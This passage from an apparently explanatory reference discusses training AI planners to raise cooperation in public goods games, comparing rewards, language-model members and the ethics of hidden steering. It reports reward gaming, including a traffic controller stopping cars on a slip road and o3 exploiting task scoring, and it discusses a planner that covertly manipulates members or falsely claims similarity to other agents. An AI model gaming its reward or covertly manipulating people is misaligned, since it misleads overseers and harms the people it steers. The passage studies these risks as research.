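| Fixed rule | | | | | – |
| Trained on total | | | | | |
| Trained on share | | | | | |
| Trained on net welfare | | | | | |

Each cell for a trained planner should show the average over runs, with the lowest and highest run beside it. The fixed rule could be "give a full token every round". If the planner is a member with no use for tokens, the welfare and inequality columns should cover only the others. Failed runs need their own column because an average over successful and failed runs may not represent either kind.

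### Reading the scores

If each planner does best on its own measure, the two rewards conflict in this game, and the designer has to use the welfare and inequality columns to choose between the outcomes. If the planners tie and both beat the fixed rule, the choice of reward probably matters little for these members and this lever.

The results are most confusing when planners trained on one reward do better on both measures. Suppose the planners trained on the share bring in more cooperators and also more contributions than those trained on the total. Their policies would have scored higher on the total reward too, so training on the total must have failed to find them, and the share reward was easier to learn from. To check this, the designer can take a planner trained on the share and continue training it on the total. If contributions hold steady or rise, the share reward is useful for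 early training even if the total is the real aim.

Low inequality is a good result only if welfare is reasonably high. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, dividing every pool equally brought the Gini coefficient close to 0 on three of four types of network, because everyone was equally poor. On the fourth, the coefficient was close to 1, because a very few members held what little remained.

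The columns can differ widely in groups of language-model agents. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. Agents could also join an institution whose members rewarded and punished each other.

| Model | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave more than 5 | Earned per round |
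|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 49% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 93% | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 100% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 100% | 41.4 |

o1-preview and o3-mini gave almost the same amount. With the threshold for a cooperator at 15 tokens, o1-preview has far more cooperators, but with the threshold just above 5, o3-mini has nearly twice as many. The o1-preview figures come from a single run. GPT-4o-mini gave more than GPT-4o and had more high contributors, yet it earned less. From contributions alone, it would have earned about 48.9 tokens per round. Punishment, which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, probably explains most of the shortfall.

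### Meeting a reward without serving its purpose

An agent games its reward when it scores higher while doing worse at what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a pair of rewards as open to gaming if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a pair cannot be gamed only if both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. A designer who rewards contributions but wants welfare should therefore expect some policies to raise one and lower the other, unless the rules of the game make the two rise and fall together.

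*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic controller that drove some of the cars merging onto a simulated motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded the controller for the average speed of all cars. Controllers with small neural networks merged normally. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time. The change came abruptly as the networks grew, so a planner that passes its tests may fail them with a larger network or after longer training.

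More capable systems still do this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but under 1% at another. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set. A planner can find weaknesses in its reward by trial and error over thousands of games, even if it can't see the formula.

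Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap between measure and purpose in a public goods game, though nobody had trained the agents to exploit it. Letting four agents exchange a one-word message raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. A planner rewarded for total contributions would have learned to let the agents communicate. When the multiplier was 4 instead of 1.6, communication raised both contributions and payoffs, but with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns to each player the full amount they contribute.

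For the planners in this reference, the main failures to look for are these:

| What the planner brings about | Reward that encourages it | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions bunched just over the line | Share | The share drops sharply when the line moves up by 0.1 |
| A few members carrying the total | Total | The largest givers earn less than they would without a planner |
| Heavy spending | Both | Contributions rise but net welfare doesn't |
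| Dependence on the planner | Both | Contributions collapse when the planner withdraws |

The designer can find the first two by plotting individual contributions and earnings instead of group averages. In the four-member game, the planner can spend roughly 3 tokens on payments for each extra token contributed before the group is worse off. Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 to group payoff, while payments with an efficiency of 0.8 lose 0.2 per token spent.

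To test whether groups depend on the planner, the designer can switch it off halfway through some games and compare the later rounds with the same rounds in groups that never had one. Without that comparison, the ordinary decline in contributions could look like a collapse caused by switching the planner off. Dependence can be acceptable if the planner is cheap to run, since it can stay on, but the designer should know about it before anyone turns the planner off. If the planner can exclude people, all these measures should also cover the people it has excluded.

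### Testing with other members

A planner trained only with conditional cooperators may fail with anyone else. If a group has three ordinary members, and each can be a conditional cooperator, a free rider or an unconditional cooperator, there are only ten possible groups, so a designer can test them all. Each group needs its own baseline without a planner, because two unconditional cooperators will produce a high score whatever the planner does, and a group with one committed free rider can never have more than two cooperators.

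The designer can then weight the ten results by how common they expect each type to be, but should also look at the worst result. A planner that does well on average may still be giving steadily to groups in which nobody responds.

Small trials with people should come next, because even a well-fitted simulation can leave out what matters to them. The trials should use the same information and number of rounds as the eventual application. Each group counts as one observation, since its members influence each other.

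### Language-model agents as members

Language models could take part in such a group on their users' behalf. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. The four conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never gave 5 or fewer. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal, and o1-mini's explanations included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

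Whether a model reasons no longer seems to be the main difference among later models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models almost always defected in dilemmas played once, including a three-player public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off. One reason may be that the instructions told every agent to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, which never free-rode in the 15-round game, free-rode about 80% of the time in the one-shot public goods game.

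Many newer reasoning models do cooperate when the game is repeated. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones, much like conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperation is easier in a two-player game, because a player can respond to a defector without hurting anyone else.

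Cooperation rates also differ widely between developers' models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its reasoning ability was. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. A planner that works with one model may therefore stop working when that model is updated.

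The same model can behave very differently in different set-ups. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and in *The Memory Curse* (2026) it cooperated almost 100% of the time in a public goods game when answering without explicit reasoning. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22% after its opponent had defected. Memory can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions when it was shown one past round and in 25% when it was shown 80.

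These agents can also respond badly to a planner that leads by giving. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a contribution target to avoid a likely loss. Most agents gave less as the researchers added seats for Grok 4.20, a generous contributor. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped giving once the group had reached the target, a sensible choice with no counterpart in the standard public goods game. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. With members like Luna, a planner's generosity could lower the total contributions it was trying to raise.

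The last round needs a separate score. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. An average over the game would barely show this drop, which matters if the real group has a known end date.

Language models are less useful as substitutes for people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the standard four-player game for ten rounds with small open-weight models. Eight of eleven matched typical human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of the models gave more at the end than at the start, whereas people usually give less. A simple simulated conditional cooperator contributed 48% of its tokens at the start and 7% at the end, much closer to what people do.

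Bin Tareaf also found that swapping the order of the two options in a Prisoner's Dilemma lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A designer should therefore vary the wording before concluding that a planner caused a change. The small models can still serve as extreme cases. Qwen3-8B gave everything in both the first and last rounds, while Qwen3-32B gave 15% in the first and nothing in the last.

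### Combining several aims

If no single measure covers what the designer wants, the simplest combination is a weighted sum. Take a group of four ordinary members and three policies. Policy A gets three members to give everything and one nothing. Policy B gets everyone to give 0.55. Policy C gives results in between, averaged over a game. With w as the weight on the average contribution, the score is

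w × average contribution + (1 − w) × share of cooperators

| Policy | Average contribution | Share | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 75% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.55 | 100% | 0.775 | 0.730 |
| C | 0.64 | 85% | 0.745 | 0.724 |

The best policy changes from B to A when the weight passes about 0.56. A designer who can't say why the weight should be 0.6 rather than 0.5 hasn't justified choosing A over B. It helps to report the range of weights over which each policy ranks first.

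Policy C does not come first under any weight, though it might be the compromise the designer wants. A floor on the share of cooperators can select it. If the planner must maximise contributions while keeping at least 80% of members cooperating, A is ruled out and C beats B. A floor is also easier to discuss with the group than a weight, because people can say what level of participation they would accept.

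The designer has to specify whether the floor applies to every group or only on average. A planner that used A in four games out of five and B in the fifth would average 80% cooperators and a contribution of 0.71. It would beat C on average, but four groups in five would fall below the floor.

A common way to train with a floor is to add a penalty for missing it, raising the penalty while the planner falls short and lowering it when the planner exceeds the floor. At any moment the planner is still training on a weighted sum, so it may swing between A and B without settling on C. The designer should check the finished planner against the floor rather than assume the penalty worked.

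Fairness-sensitive welfare functions start from what each member earns. A sum ignores how earnings are distributed. A product gives more weight to a gain for a member who earns little. A max-min function depends only on what the worst-off member earns. The table applies all three to the four-member game.

| Outcome | Sum of earnings | Product | Worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
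| One member gives everything | 4.60 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Three members give everything | 5.80 | 3.80 | 1.20 |
| All give 0.55 | 5.32 | 3.13 | 1.33 |

The product is still higher for three full givers than for four moderate ones. It is even slightly higher for the lone giver's group than for one in which nobody gives, although the giver loses 60% of their tokens. Only the max-min function protects that member, but using it would also mean rejecting a large gain for three people to avoid a tiny loss for the fourth. A designer who mainly wants to prevent exploitation could maximise the sum while requiring that nobody earns less than they would without the planner.

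### The people being steered

A planner can pass all these tests without its members knowing it exists. Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe theirs as a social planner "with an invisible hand". It gives members no advice they could refuse, and they had no part in choosing its reward. McKee and colleagues' players could reject each recommended link. Koster and colleagues told players the trained planner's objective, and their earlier planner learned from simulated votes based on human play. Players did not set the objective directly in any of these studies.

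One can reasonably argue for letting the planner influence members unobtrusively. It fines nobody, and members can still give whatever they like. Telling them about its influence may also destroy the benefit. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or not, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants didn't overcome this bias against bots even after the bot had cooperated with them.

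The main objection is that this hidden steering is manipulation, even for a good cause. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone's behaviour, intentionally and covertly. A planner whose reward depends only on what others contribute has such an incentive, and training selects its gifts for their effect on the others. If members think the fourth player is simply generous, the influence is also covert. They may keep giving out of loyalty to a player that never meaningfully shared the cost.

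Even a well-intended planner can leave the members poorer if it gives too little, while total contributions and the share of cooperators both rise. People who don't know about the planner can't notice this or object.

Similar concerns arise when the members are language models acting for users. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, though such signals were much less effective with more than two players. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. A planner that could send messages might learn to claim a similarity that doesn't exist, which would harm the users if the other agents defected.

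Disclosure doesn't always weaken an intervention. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found that a default amount raised contributions to climate protection whether or not they told people about its likely influence. This result may not hold for a bot posing as a group member, so a designer should test disclosure by telling only some groups about the planner and its objective.

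If the planner still helps when members know about it, there is little reason to hide it. If the benefit disappears, members may be prejudiced against machines or have a considered objection to being steered, and the designer can ask them which. Either way, the group can decide before play begins whether to use the planner, what it should aim for and how to remove it. Participants in an undisclosed test should be told about the planner afterwards and allowed to withdraw their data.
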